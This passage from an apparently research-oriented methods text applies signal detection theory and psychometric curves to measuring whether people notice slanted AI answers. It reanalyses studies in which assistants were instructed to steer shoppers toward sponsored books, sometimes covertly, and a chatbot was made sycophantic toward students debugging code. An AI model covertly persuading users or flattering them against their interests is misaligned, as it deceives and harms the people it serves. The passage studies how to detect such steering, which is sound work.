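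The model treats these deviations as random draws from bell curves centered on zero and estimates how widely they spread. This adds only a few numbers to estimate, however many readers take part. Moscatelli and colleagues note that language researchers adopted models of this kind before most psychophysicists did.

Physical stimuli rarely need a term like wⱼ, because every turn at a gain of 1.2 is the same stimulus. Texts with the same nominal lean can come across differently, so leaving the term out can make the estimate misleading. Suppose an experimenter writes one answer for each of the seven leans, and the perceived lean of texts with the same nominal lean has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated PSE would then typically be off by about 0.2 because of those seven texts alone. Recruiting thousands more readers would shrink the confidence interval but not this error, since they would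 all read the same seven answers.

Variation between texts also flattens a single reader's curve. For a reader whose own standard deviation is 1, the same variation widens the measured threshold range by about 12 percent. The model can't separate this variation from the reader's own inconsistency unless many readers judge the same texts, which helps because a misleading text misleads most of them in the same direction.

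The curve for the typical reader differs from the curve for the whole population. In the earlier example, each reader's curve has a standard deviation of 1, and PSEs also vary across readers with a standard deviation of 1. If an answer leans one unit above the average PSE, the typical reader says "leans my way" 84 percent of the time, but the figure across all readers is 76 percent. A psychologist studying discrimination needs the typical reader's curve, while a company estimating how many of its users will recognize a slant needs the population curve.

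Ordinary mixed models still fix the ends of the curve at 0 and 1. Balestrucci and colleagues provide code for a Bayesian version that also estimates a lapse rate for each person. A Bayesian model starts from a stated range of plausible values and updates it with the data, which helps keep the estimates sensible when a reader has completed only a few trials.

### The cost in reading time

Suppose that a reader completes 110 trials, as in the 2010 rotation experiment. At 400 words a trial and 240 words a minute, the reading takes

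110 × 400 / 240 = 183 minutes

or about three hours. That leaves out breaks and the time spent answering.

Even 110 trials may not be enough. Wichmann and Hill concluded that 120 were too few for reliable estimates with some choices of stimulus strength. Jones, Kalwarowsky and colleagues say in *Optimizing the rapid measurement of detection thresholds in infants* (2015) that an accurate curve typically takes hundreds of trials. In *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot* (Revina and Maus, 2020), each participant judged 1,000 pairs of moving stripes, 40 for every combination of condition and stripe density. Reading 1,000 trials of 400 words each would take 28 hours.

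Using shorter passages is the simplest way to save time. At 100 words per trial, 110 trials take 46 minutes. But thresholds depend on how much text people see, so the result would apply to short answers and not to the longer ones assistants often give.

An experimenter could also divide the trials among readers. They could choose 21 topics on which readers have said where they stand, and write each topic's answer at all seven leans, making 147 texts for each side of the argument. Each reader would see only one version of each topic's answer, with three topics at each lean. Different readers would see a given topic at different leans, so the model could separate the effect of a topic from the effect of its lean. The reading would take each person 35 minutes.

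With 70 readers, this design would produce 1,470 judgments from about 41 hours of reading in total. If PSEs had a standard deviation of 1 across readers and 0.5 across topics, the estimate of the typical reader's PSE would be uncertain by about a third of a unit in either direction. That would be precise enough to detect a PSE well away from zero, but not a small bias.

The design gives much less precise estimates for any one person. With 21 judgments, an individual's PSE is uncertain by about one unit either way, a third of the distance from balanced to extreme, and there are far too few trials to estimate each person's slope. Franchak, Hospodar and Adolph (2025) faced a similar problem when measuring people's ability at throwing and walking tasks. They found that assuming the wrong slope led to unacceptably large errors, so they estimated the slope from the whole sample and used it for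 each person. Doing the same for readers would leave only the location of each person's curve to estimate, but it would hide any real differences in how well people discriminate.

### Choosing the next dose from the last answer

Adaptive methods need fewer trials because they concentrate on informative doses. If a reader has already recognized ten answers with a lean of +3, an eleventh adds almost no information.

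The staircase is the simplest adaptive method. In forced choice, the experimenter lowers the dose after a correct answer and raises it after a wrong one. The relative size of the steps determines where the staircase settles. Let p be the desired share of correct answers. At the right dose, the average movement should be zero, which requires

step up / step down = p / (1 − p)

For a 75 percent threshold, the step up must be three times the step down. When a reader is right three times out of four, the staircase then takes three small steps down for every large step up and stays at about the same level. With equal steps, it drifts toward 50 percent correct, which is chance. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* that an earlier study of acceleration in cars had this flaw. In a signed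 comparison, equal steps are correct for finding the PSE. The staircase settles there if the experimenter lowers the lean after "leans my way" and raises it after "leans against me".

In Bayesian placement, the computer keeps a list of possible curves with a probability for each. Before each trial, it works out which dose is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the curve. It presents that dose, then uses the answer to update the probabilities. A version called psi-marginal chooses doses to reduce uncertainty about the threshold and treats the slope and lapse rate as nuisance parameters.

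Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated experiments of 60 to 120 trials. With 60 trials, the threshold estimates from psi-marginal were 11 times less biased and 2.5 times more repeatable than those from the method of constant stimuli. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged constant stimuli, as they acknowledge, because the fit assumed a lapse rate of 1.75 percent while the simulated observers' rates varied from 0.5 to 3.5 percent.

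This advantage is much smaller with text. An experimenter can play a tone a hundred times without giving the listener any clues, but a reader who has already judged an answer about rent control will remember it. An adaptive method keeps returning to doses near the threshold, and each return requires a text the reader hasn't seen. If 40 of 60 trials fall on two doses, the experimenter needs about 20 new texts for each. Because the experimenter doesn't know a reader's threshold in advance, every dose needs a similar supply.

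A language model could write new answers on demand, but no one would have checked their slant. An answer meant to have a slant of +1 might read like +2. The method would then adjust to errors in the text as if they came from the reader, and those errors would be unlikely to average out over only 60 trials.

Adaptive methods also depend heavily on the assumption that more slant is easier to notice. When Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell, methods that assumed a steady rise overestimated thresholds by more than 4,000 percent on average. Constant stimuli did just as badly when the fitted curve was assumed to rise steadily. Allowing the curve to fall brought the typical bias below 5 percent for every method. With psi-marginal at 120 trials, it made the estimates no worse even when the simulated curve rose steadily. Since readers may take extreme praise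 for a joke, an experiment on sycophancy should probably allow for a fall.

Kuss et al. (2005) warn that trials concentrated around one point give poor estimates of the rest of the curve. An experiment meant to estimate both thresholds and a lapse rate has to include doses far from the PSE.

With text, the experimenter can compromise by adapting between groups of readers. A pilot group reads answers across the full range of leans. The experimenter then writes and checks the main study's texts, most with leans near the thresholds found in the pilot, plus a few extreme ones to measure lapses. This keeps some of the saving, and every text is ready before the main study begins.

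### Signs of a bad fit

Software will return a PSE and a threshold for almost any set of answers, so someone has to look at the fitted curves. Lilljebjörn and colleagues' study shows several things that can go wrong. Nine expert truck drivers felt two accelerations in a simulator and said whether the second was lower or higher than the first. The two accelerations differed by 4 to 12 percent, and each driver completed 20 trials with each of three simulator settings.

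A flat curve is the most obvious warning that the PSE estimate may be unreliable. The PSE is the negative of the intercept divided by the slope, so when the slope is near zero, the estimate can take almost any value. A participant with a flat curve may be unable to detect the stimulus, may not be paying attention or may have misunderstood the question.

A threshold outside the tested range is a related sign. One driver's just-noticeable difference, the distance from the PSE to a threshold, came out at 24 percent with one setting, twice the largest difference tested, and at 3.9 percent with another. Of the 27 estimates, 13 were below 4 percent, the smallest difference tested, so they depended on the assumed shape of the curve between −4 and +4 percent. Lilljebjörn and colleagues concede that 20 trials were too few. If a reader's upper threshold comes out at a lean of 5 on a scale that ends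 at 3, the accurate result to report is "above 3".

A point that falls where the curve should rise may be due to chance. With 20 responses per dose, a true rate of 65 percent will often appear as 55 or 75. In one study, a driver's responses were so scattered that the researchers suspected learning, fatigue or lapses of attention. If many readers show a drop at the same dose, the texts are the more likely cause. The experimenter should check the texts at that dose and refit the curve leaving out one at a time, to see whether a single badly written text is responsible.

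A more formal check measures the total distance between the points and the curve, then compares it with the distances in data simulated from the curve. Wichmann and Hill prefer simulation to standard statistical tables, which can be unreliable for such small samples. If the real points are much farther from the curve than the simulated ones, the curve may have the wrong shape, the reader's behavior may have changed during the experiment, or one answer may have influenced the next. Researchers seldom check whether answers influenced each other. Fründ et al. (2014) examined a year of articles in two journals and found that only 1 of 54 relevant articles had checked and corrected for this. Points can also lie too close to the curve, which may mean that someone removed the ones that fit poorly. The invented rent control data fit almost perfectly, which would be suspicious in real data.

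Someone who answers at random should produce a flat curve, but with few trials, chance can make it look like the curve of someone responding to the stimuli. In the simulations by Chopin and colleagues that allowed the curve to fall, the method of constant stimuli produced a measurable threshold for random responders more than half the time. The psi-marginal method did so in about 4 percent of cases with 60 trials and almost never with 120.

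Experimenters often drop participants with flat curves, which is risky when the study measures how much people notice. Someone who reads every answer carefully and still can't tell which way it leans has the highest threshold in the study. Removing that person along with the careless readers would make users look more perceptive than they are. Questions about the content of each answer can help separate the two groups, since a careful reader will know what the answer said about rents even without noticing its slant.

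## Separating what users can tell from what they are willing to report

A reader may notice a slant and still answer "no". In the data, that answer looks the same as one from a reader who noticed nothing.

### Why a "noticed it" rate does not measure sensitivity

Consider two readers who both have a d′ of 1, just above the usual forced-choice threshold. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c shows how often each will say "yes" to slanted answers (H) and to honest ones (F):

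H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Two readers can be equally good at telling slanted answers from honest ones but differ in how readily they report slant. One, with a criterion of 0.5, flags 50 percent of the slanted answers and 16 percent of the honest ones. The other is more cautious, with a criterion of 1.5, and flags 16 and 2 percent respectively. A study that counted only reports of slant would make the first reader look about three times as perceptive. Subtracting the false alarms doesn't correct this, because the first reader still scores 34 percentage points and the second 14.

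Readers who flag slanted answers at the same rate can also differ in how well they tell them from honest ones. A reader who flags half the slanted answers has a d′ of 0 if they also flag half the honest ones, 1 if they flag 16 percent of the honest ones, and 2 if they flag 2 percent.

Thresholds from yes/no experiments have the same weakness. Suppose the threshold is the dose at which a reader says "yes" half the time. At that dose z(H) is zero, so d′ equals −z(F), which depends only on how often the reader flags honest answers. If d′ grows in proportion to the dose, a reader with a 2 percent false-alarm rate will have about twice the threshold of an equally sensitive reader with a 16 percent rate. It is better to calculate d′ at each dose, using the same honest answers for F throughout, and define the threshold as the dose at which d′ reaches a fixed value such as 1.

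### Equal sensitivity with different criteria

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, provide a real example in which the observers are language models. They asked each model benchmark questions and kept those it answered consistently. A simulated user then disputed the answer. The signal was that the user's correction was right, so giving way to a correct user was a hit and giving way to a mistaken one was a false alarm. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro were:

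| What the user did | Gave way to a correct user | Gave way to a mistaken user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed expertise | 55.5% | 5.3% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| Kept repeating the answer | 82.8% | 21.3% | 1.72 | −0.07 |

Repetition made the model much more willing to give way, but no better or worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. The number of challenges may explain part of the change, since users who repeated themselves had up to five turns and those who claimed expertise had three. The exact match in d′ is also partly luck, because each estimate has a confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1. These results illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about how human users respond to a slanted assistant.

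Basta and colleagues also told GPT-6 Luna, a related model, to change its answer only if a fresh check supported the change. When users claimed expertise, this instruction reduced the model's mistaken concessions from 6.7 to 0.7 percent, but it also reduced justified concessions from 60.8 to 31.9 percent. Because d′ hardly changed, the model seems mostly to have become less willing to concede, rather than better at judging when it should. A lesson on manipulation could make human readers more willing to flag any answer, so they might flag more slanted answers without having become better at spotting them.

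Experiments on people show that a criterion can move without a clear change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others received help from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Three of the four kinds of help included a recommendation, and these lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone. The help had no significant effect on sensitivity (d′). People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

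### People who say they noticed nothing

Vision researchers have long relied on the question "Did you notice anything unusual?" to study inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task miss something in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) checked the answers by asking the same question of people who had been shown nothing unusual.

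In their largest experiment, about 8,000 people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display. For three-quarters of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the screen for five seconds. Of those shown the shape, 71 percent said they had noticed something, compared with 7 percent of the others. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.01 and a criterion of 0.45. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84 percent of those shown the shape would have answered "yes", and the share who seemed blind to it would have fallen from 29 to 16 percent.

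Some of the people who answered "no" had registered something. In another experiment, a red line appeared briefly on the left or right, and 29 percent of people denied noticing anything. When Nartker and colleagues asked them which side the line had been on, 64 percent of them answered correctly. Even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. The effects were small, though. Among those who missed the moving shape, d′ was 0.12 for its color and 0.23 for its form. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people underreport a faint awareness, but information can also guide a guess without any awareness.

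The same design would suit an assistant, with one question after an ordinary conversation. But if the experimenters followed up by asking which headphones the assistant favored, a user could answer correctly by remembering its recommendation, without having noticed that it was unfair. If the conversation covered both headphones and kettles, the experimenters could instead reveal that they had slanted the assistant's advice on one of them and ask which.

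Because each person gives only one response, d′ and c can describe only the group, which Nartker and colleagues call a "super subject". If people differ in how cautious they are, the group looks less sensitive than its members. For example, if their cut-offs vary with the same standard deviation as the suspicion produced by the assistant's different answers, a true d′ of 1 would be measured as 1/√2, or about 0.71.

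### Telling AI text from human text

Researchers have applied signal detection theory to readers' judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three to work on tasks by text chat, without revealing that some teammates were AI agents. Afterward, participants labeled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labeled 31.7 percent of the AI agents as AI, but also 27.6 percent of the humans, so d′ was only 0.12, with a confidence interval that included zero.

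Participants in Yan and colleagues' study were clearly reluctant to call a teammate AI. The criterion, c, calculated from their response rates, is 0.54, or 0.37 without the "not sure" answers. Yan and colleagues describe this bias toward "human" as slight because another measure, β, was 1.065, and a β of 1 means no bias. But β equals e^(c × d′), so when d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 unless the bias is enormous. Studies of weak slants will also produce d′ values near zero, so they should report c instead of β.

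Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, used forced choice in a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. More than 3,800 people read short stories, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a GPT model. Sometimes they had to pick the AI's answer and sometimes the human's. These questions are logically equivalent, because identifying one author also identifies the other, but people did better when looking for the AI:

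| Judge | Model that wrote the AI answers | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

A question's wording can change measured sensitivity as well as bias. Readers asked "Which answer is slanted?" may have a lower threshold than readers asked "Which answer is fair?", even if both groups see the same pairs of answers.

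GPT-4's negative score means it usually picked the AI's answer when asked for the human's. Whichever author it was asked to identify, it tended to choose the longer answer, which was usually the AI's. If Zhao and colleagues had asked only for the AI's answer, GPT-4 would have seemed moderately good at recognizing its own writing.

### How bias enters each design

Forced choice removes the reluctance to accuse, but readers can still favor one position. GPT-4 was also biased toward the answer presented first, with a criterion of −0.715 when the task was to identify the AI. Suppose a human reader had the same bias and would score 75 percent without it. The reader would be right 92 percent of the time when the slanted answer came first and 48 percent when it came second. The average is 70 percent, so position bias makes the reader look less sensitive.

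Randomizing the order doesn't restore the lost 5 points, but it lets the experimenter correct for them by scoring the two orders separately:

d′ = [z(share correct when the slant is first) + z(share correct when it is second)] / √2

For this reader the result is 0.95, the same as for an unbiased reader who scores 75 percent. The formula assumes that the bias stays constant, but in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, observers favored whichever response had been correct on recent trials, and this habit weakened over several days of practice. Readers whose scores rise during an experiment may therefore be losing a bias rather than getting better at recognizing slant.

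In a yes/no task, a habit of answering "no" when unsure raises the criterion, which lowers both hits and false alarms. Participants in the "or not" walking experiment are suspected of having this habit.

A signed comparison is harder to interpret. The invented rent control supporter from the worked example had a PSE of 0.5, half a unit toward the reader's own side. Let b be the amount by which the reader's perception shifts every answer toward their own side. Let k be the perceived lean at which they start to say "leans my way". If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the reader's perception, then for an answer with a lean of x,

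probability of "leans my way" = Φ((x + b − k) / σ)

The probability is 50 percent when x equals k − b, so the PSE is k − b. A PSE of 0.5 could come from a reader who perceives every answer as half a unit more hostile than it is (b = −0.5, k = 0), or from one who perceives the lean accurately but won't call an answer friendly until it leans half a unit their way (b = 0, k = 0.5). Readers with the same k − b produce identical curves, so running more trials can't distinguish them.

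*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* makes the same point about vision. Behavior shows where a person's criterion lies relative to their internal responses, but not where either lies on its own. Expected rewards and beliefs about which stimulus is more common can also shift a curve. A rent control supporter who thinks that most AI assistants oppose rent control might answer "leans against me" whenever unsure, and the resulting PSE would reflect their opinion of AI assistants in general.

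### The assumption of honesty

Outside the laboratory, most people read messages without wondering whether each one is deceptive. Truth-default theory, introduced by the communication researcher Timothy Levine in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. This habit makes communication efficient, and it usually leads to correct beliefs because most messages are honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties among the triggers.

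A researcher's question can also trigger suspicion. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) notes that psychologists often have assistants pose as fellow participants. Real participants detect this deception close to 0 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they almost never suspect it and so don't try to guess.

People asked to judge whether someone is lying do only slightly better than chance. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which people correctly classified 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies. If we treat these averages as the results of one judge trying to spot lies, d′ is about 0.20 and c about 0.18. Levine's experiments found that warning people about deception made them better at recognizing lies and worse at recognizing truths,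 with little change in overall accuracy, as would happen if the warning lowered their criterion for calling something a lie.

Such a judge also becomes more accurate when lies are rarer. With equal numbers of truths and lies, the judge is right 54 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the messages are true, the judge is right 60 percent of the time, with no gain in ability. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues found a steady rise of this kind in three experiments that varied the proportion of lies. Percent correct on single answers is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity when slanted and honest answers are not equally common.

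Researchers disagree about whether people believe others by default. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Chris Street compare truth-default theory with Street's rival account, in which people make an informed guess from whatever they know, including how common lying is. Both accounts predict that unprompted users will report little slant. On Street's account, this is because users have a high criterion. On Levine's, many users never make a judgment, so there may be no criterion to measure. An experiment that warned users would do little to settle which account is right, because the warning would be a trigger on Levine's account and useful information on Street's. Both theories also concern communication between people, and users may give software more or less benefit of the doubt than they give a person.

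### What base rates do to the criterion

Signal detection theory can show how cautious a reader should be. Let x be the suspicion an answer causes, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the averages for honest and slanted answers. If suspicion has the same spread for both kinds, a suspicion of x multiplies the odds that the answer is slanted by e^(d′x). A reader who wants to make as few errors as possible should say "yes" when slant becomes more likely than honesty. If a share p of all answers are slanted, that happens at

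best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a reader with a d′ of 1, the best criterion is 0 when half the answers are slanted, and the reader then reports 69 percent of the slanted ones. When 5 percent are slanted, the best criterion is 2.94, and the reader reports 0.7 percent of them. A reader who reports most slanted answers in the laboratory could therefore sensibly report fewer than one in a hundred at home, where slanted answers may be rarer. A reader with a d′ of 2 would still report 32 percent of the slanted answers when 5 percent of answers are slanted.

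Real readers pick up on how common slanted answers are, even though they don't make this calculation. Participants in a study where half the answers are slanted learn that slant is common, so their criterion for reporting it will probably be lower than in daily life. The study's estimate of d′ may still apply outside the laboratory, but the rate at which participants report noticing slant almost certainly won't.

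### Ways to measure and reduce bias

The most important safeguard is to include many honest conversations as controls. Suppose 30 percent of people report a slant after a slanted conversation. If 5 percent also report one after an honest conversation, d′ is 1.12, but if 1 percent do, it is 1.80. In a control group of 100, the difference between those two rates is only four people. Measuring a low false-alarm rate therefore requires a large control group, such as the roughly 2,000 people used in the vision experiment with the moving shape.

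Reversing the question is an easy check for response bias. *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* found that a disk containing a recognizable three-dimensional shape looked brighter than one containing random lines. Observers might have chosen the recognizable disk whenever they were unsure, so the researchers asked seven of them which disk looked darker. A habit of choosing the recognizable disk would have made it seem darker this time, but it still looked about 8 percent brighter. Readers could likewise judge which of two answers is more slanted in one block of trials and which is fairer in another. Someone who always picks the first answer or the longer one would then contradict themselves.

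To find out whether a PSE reflects perception, Morgan and colleagues recommend comparisons in which a simple rule for answering when unsure can't produce the same results as a perceptual shift. In one of their designs, observers decide which of two pairs of dots is closer to vertical, while a background tilt varies from trial to trial. For text, the rent control supporter could see two answers, one leaning +1 (toward their side) and one leaning −1, and choose the more balanced. If an answer leaning +0.5 sounds balanced to this reader, the +1 answer will seem more balanced than the −1 answer. A reader who always picks the answer that favors their own side would make the same choice, so some pairs should contain two answers that favor it, with leans of +1 and +2. A reader whose perception has shifted should then choose +1, while one who picks by side should choose +2.

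Experimenters can also vary the base rate. Slanted answers might make up 10 percent of what one group reads and 50 percent of what another reads, with each group told its proportion. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson did something similar by telling raters that 20, 50 or 80 percent of speakers would be truthful. If c changes between the groups and d′ doesn't, the model fits, and the experimenter has some basis for estimating how people would respond when slant is even rarer.

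Confidence ratings provide several criteria from the same reader. Instead of "yes" or "no", the reader chooses "surely honest", "probably honest", "probably slanted" or "surely slanted". The experimenter then counts the answers above each possible cut-off. A reader with a d′ of 1 might produce these results:

| Ratings counted as "yes" | Slanted answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Surely slanted" only | 16% | 2% |
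| "Surely slanted" or "probably slanted" | 50% | 16% |
| Everything except "surely honest" | 84% | 50% |

The top two rows match the two readers at the start of this section, but here both come from one person. Plotting hits against false alarms gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen slanted answer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. With fine enough ratings, this area equals the expected score in forced choice, which is 76 percent for this reader.

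In Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, confidence ratings revealed far more than yes/no answers. Four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written German chat messages, and none called more than 16 percent of the AI messages AI. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "human", yet its confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Human readers of the same messages scored 0.82, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3.

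Ratings also let the experimenter test whether suspicion has the same spread for honest and slanted answers. If it does, the points form a straight line with a slope of 1 when the experimenter converts the hit and false-alarm rates to z values. Slanted answers may well vary more, because some are clumsy and others subtle. Suppose their spread is 1.5 times that of honest answers, and the averages are one honest standard deviation apart. A reader with 16 percent false alarms would then have an apparent d′ of 1.00, while an equally perceptive but more cautious reader with 2 percent would seem more sensitive, with a d′ of 1.33.

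Finally, experimenters can use payments to control the criterion. If a false alarm costs more than a miss, the best criterion becomes

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Suppose half the answers are slanted, and the experimenter deducts $3 for each false alarm and $1 for each miss. A reader with a d′ of 1 does best by flagging 27 percent of slanted answers and 5 percent of honest ones. With the deductions swapped, the best rates are 95 and 73 percent. Readers tested under both schemes should have about the same d′, and a large difference would suggest that the signal detection model doesn't describe them well.

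The consequences of acting on a suspicion also matter in ordinary use. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar partly because a false accusation can hurt the accuser socially. A shopper who wrongly suspects an assistant offends nobody, but may spend an hour checking reviews to avoid overpaying by $10. The same shopper might check much more readily if the assistant were recommending a mortgage.

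## What existing user studies say about noticing

Experiments in which people use a slanted assistant usually report awareness as a single figure, the share of participants who said they noticed the slant. That share depends on both participants' sensitivity to the slant and their willingness to report it, but the published results sometimes include enough detail to estimate the two separately.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a book-shopping experiment with 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers. Each chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500 titles, expecting to receive it afterward. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored and assigned about 400 people to each of five conditions.

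| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of each results page | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the list, with the catalog's own description | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chat, persuasion | The model had instructions to push them strongly | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to push them without arousing suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% |
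| Chat, labeled persuasion | Strong persuasion, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 39.9% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, and the rate in the search condition was not significantly higher. The chats used five models from different companies, which did not differ significantly in any condition.

In the persuasion condition, the models praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives and often linked it to the reader's stated tastes. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model neglected or hedged about the other books, while extra praise wasn't clearly associated with their choices. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used. If it reflects a real effect, it may help explain why few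 people noticed the steering, since a flat description of another book doesn't look like a sales pitch.

### How the study scored detection

After choosing a book, participants in the chat conditions answered yes or no to the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" Those who said yes then saw a list of every book the assistant had recommended and marked the ones it seemed to favor.

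The study's main measure, "detection accuracy", is the share of the marked books that really were sponsored. Anyone who answered "no" scores zero. In the persuasion condition, 22.3 percent of people said "yes", and on average 80.1 percent of the books they marked were sponsored, so the combined score was

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9 percent

Participants who behaved very differently could have gotten a similar score without detecting anything. If everyone had said "yes" and marked books at random, detection accuracy would have been about 20 percent.

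The score was 9.5 percent for concealed persuasion and 3.6 percent for placement alone. The researchers attribute the low scores mainly to people failing to notice bias. But some people may have noticed the enthusiasm for one book without calling it "bias", especially since the question followed others about their satisfaction with the assistant.

### A rough estimate of sensitivity

Calculating d′ requires a false-alarm rate, which the experiment can't provide because every condition included some promotion. The closest substitute is chat placement, where the assistant listed the sponsored book first without arguing for it. In that condition, 43 of 403 people (10.7 percent) reported bias. Dividing the condition's detection score by the accuracy of those who said "yes" gives a similar figure, 9.6 percent. The two differ slightly because the published averages weight the five models equally.

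If we treat 10.7 percent as the false-alarm rate, the estimates are:

| Condition | d′ | 95% interval for d′ | c | Expected forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.69 | 1.00 | 63% |
| Concealed persuasion | 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.41 | 1.15 | 55% |

On these figures, people were poor at telling persuasion from placement alone and reluctant to report bias. With the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion, about 60 percent would have reported bias in the persuasion condition and 40 percent in the placement condition.

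The calculation is only an illustration, because placement was a weak signal. In the search condition, 24.4 percent of the books people marked were sponsored, close to the 20 percent expected by chance, so nearly all the reports there look like false alarms. In the chat placement condition, 37.6 percent were sponsored, which suggests that a few people had noticed the order of the list. If a fifth of the 43 reports were genuine, the false-alarm rate would be about 8.5 percent, and the d′ values would rise to about 0.6 and 0.3.

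A bigger problem is that the placement condition used the catalog's descriptions, while in the persuasion conditions the model wrote its own. A better control would have the model describe every book without favoring any, but nobody knows how many people would report bias in that condition. The d′ for persuasion would be 0.88 if 5 percent did, but only 0.08 if 20 percent did. The estimate for concealed persuasion has another weakness, because the researchers ran that condition in a second experiment a few weeks later. In that condition, 14.6 percent of people reported bias, which was not significantly higher than the rate for placement.

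Even so, some participants had clearly spotted the steering. A person with no idea which books the assistant favored might mark the one they had just chosen. In the persuasion condition, that guess would be right about 61 percent of the time, because 61 percent of people had chosen a sponsored book, but participants who reported bias were right 80 percent of the time. In the concealed persuasion condition, the guess would be right about 41 percent of the time, and those who reported bias were right 68 percent of the time.

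### Concealed persuasion was also weaker persuasion

The researchers conclude that models can make their influence nearly invisible when told to conceal it, but the instruction also made the models much less persuasive. We can compare the two effects by expressing the change in people's choices in standard deviations, as d′ does for their reports. Relative to placement alone, ordinary persuasion moved choices by 0.90 standard deviations and concealed persuasion by 0.38. The instruction therefore reduced influence by 57 percent and d′ by about 61 percent, from 0.48 to 0.19.

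The similar declines suggest that the models mostly persuaded less, rather than persuading just as well without being noticed. The conversations support this. Descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of other books in ordinary persuasion, but 29 words longer in concealed persuasion, where the models also made fewer appeals to the reader's tastes. Once the researchers accounted for the tactics and language they had measured, only 1.7 points of the 20.5-point difference in choices remained. The comparison with noticing is less certain, because the interval for d′ under concealment includes zero.

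The difference in length can serve as a crude measure of steering strength. At 0, 29 and 67 extra words, d′ is 0, 0.19 and 0.48, which is roughly linear. If that trend continued, d′ would reach 1 at around 140 extra words, about twice the largest difference in the experiment. Three points are too few to establish a curve, especially as praise, caveats and personal appeals changed along with length. Still, the trend suggests that an experiment on ordinary use may need much stronger slants to find a threshold.

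Noticing might not have changed many decisions. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and they made this choice again after learning which books were sponsored. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar after the disclosure, and five who had taken the dollar switched to the book. However, participants couldn't swap their book for a different one, which is what a shopper who felt misled would probably want.

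### Students who used two chatbots

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted faults. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot instructed to be strongly sycophantic and on the other with a chatbot given no such instructions. When a student blamed the wrong thing, the sycophantic chatbot tended to agree, while the other tended to correct the mistake.

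With the ordinary chatbot, the students achieved on average 49 percent of the improvement that fixing all the faults would have brought, compared with 5 percent with the sycophantic one.

At the end, an interviewer asked whether the students could describe any differences between the chatbots, without revealing that there were any. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed none. The paper's headline figure, that 71 percent did not notice sycophancy, combines the last two groups. The sample is small, so the share of such students who would notice sycophancy could plausibly be from 15 to 49 percent.

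Some students saw the effects of sycophancy without recognizing the cause. One felt that the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas, but thought this was because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Bo and colleagues don't list this student among the 12 who noticed a difference. To detect steering, a person has to both perceive a difference and attribute it to the assistant, which is harder when the person's own questions shape the answers.

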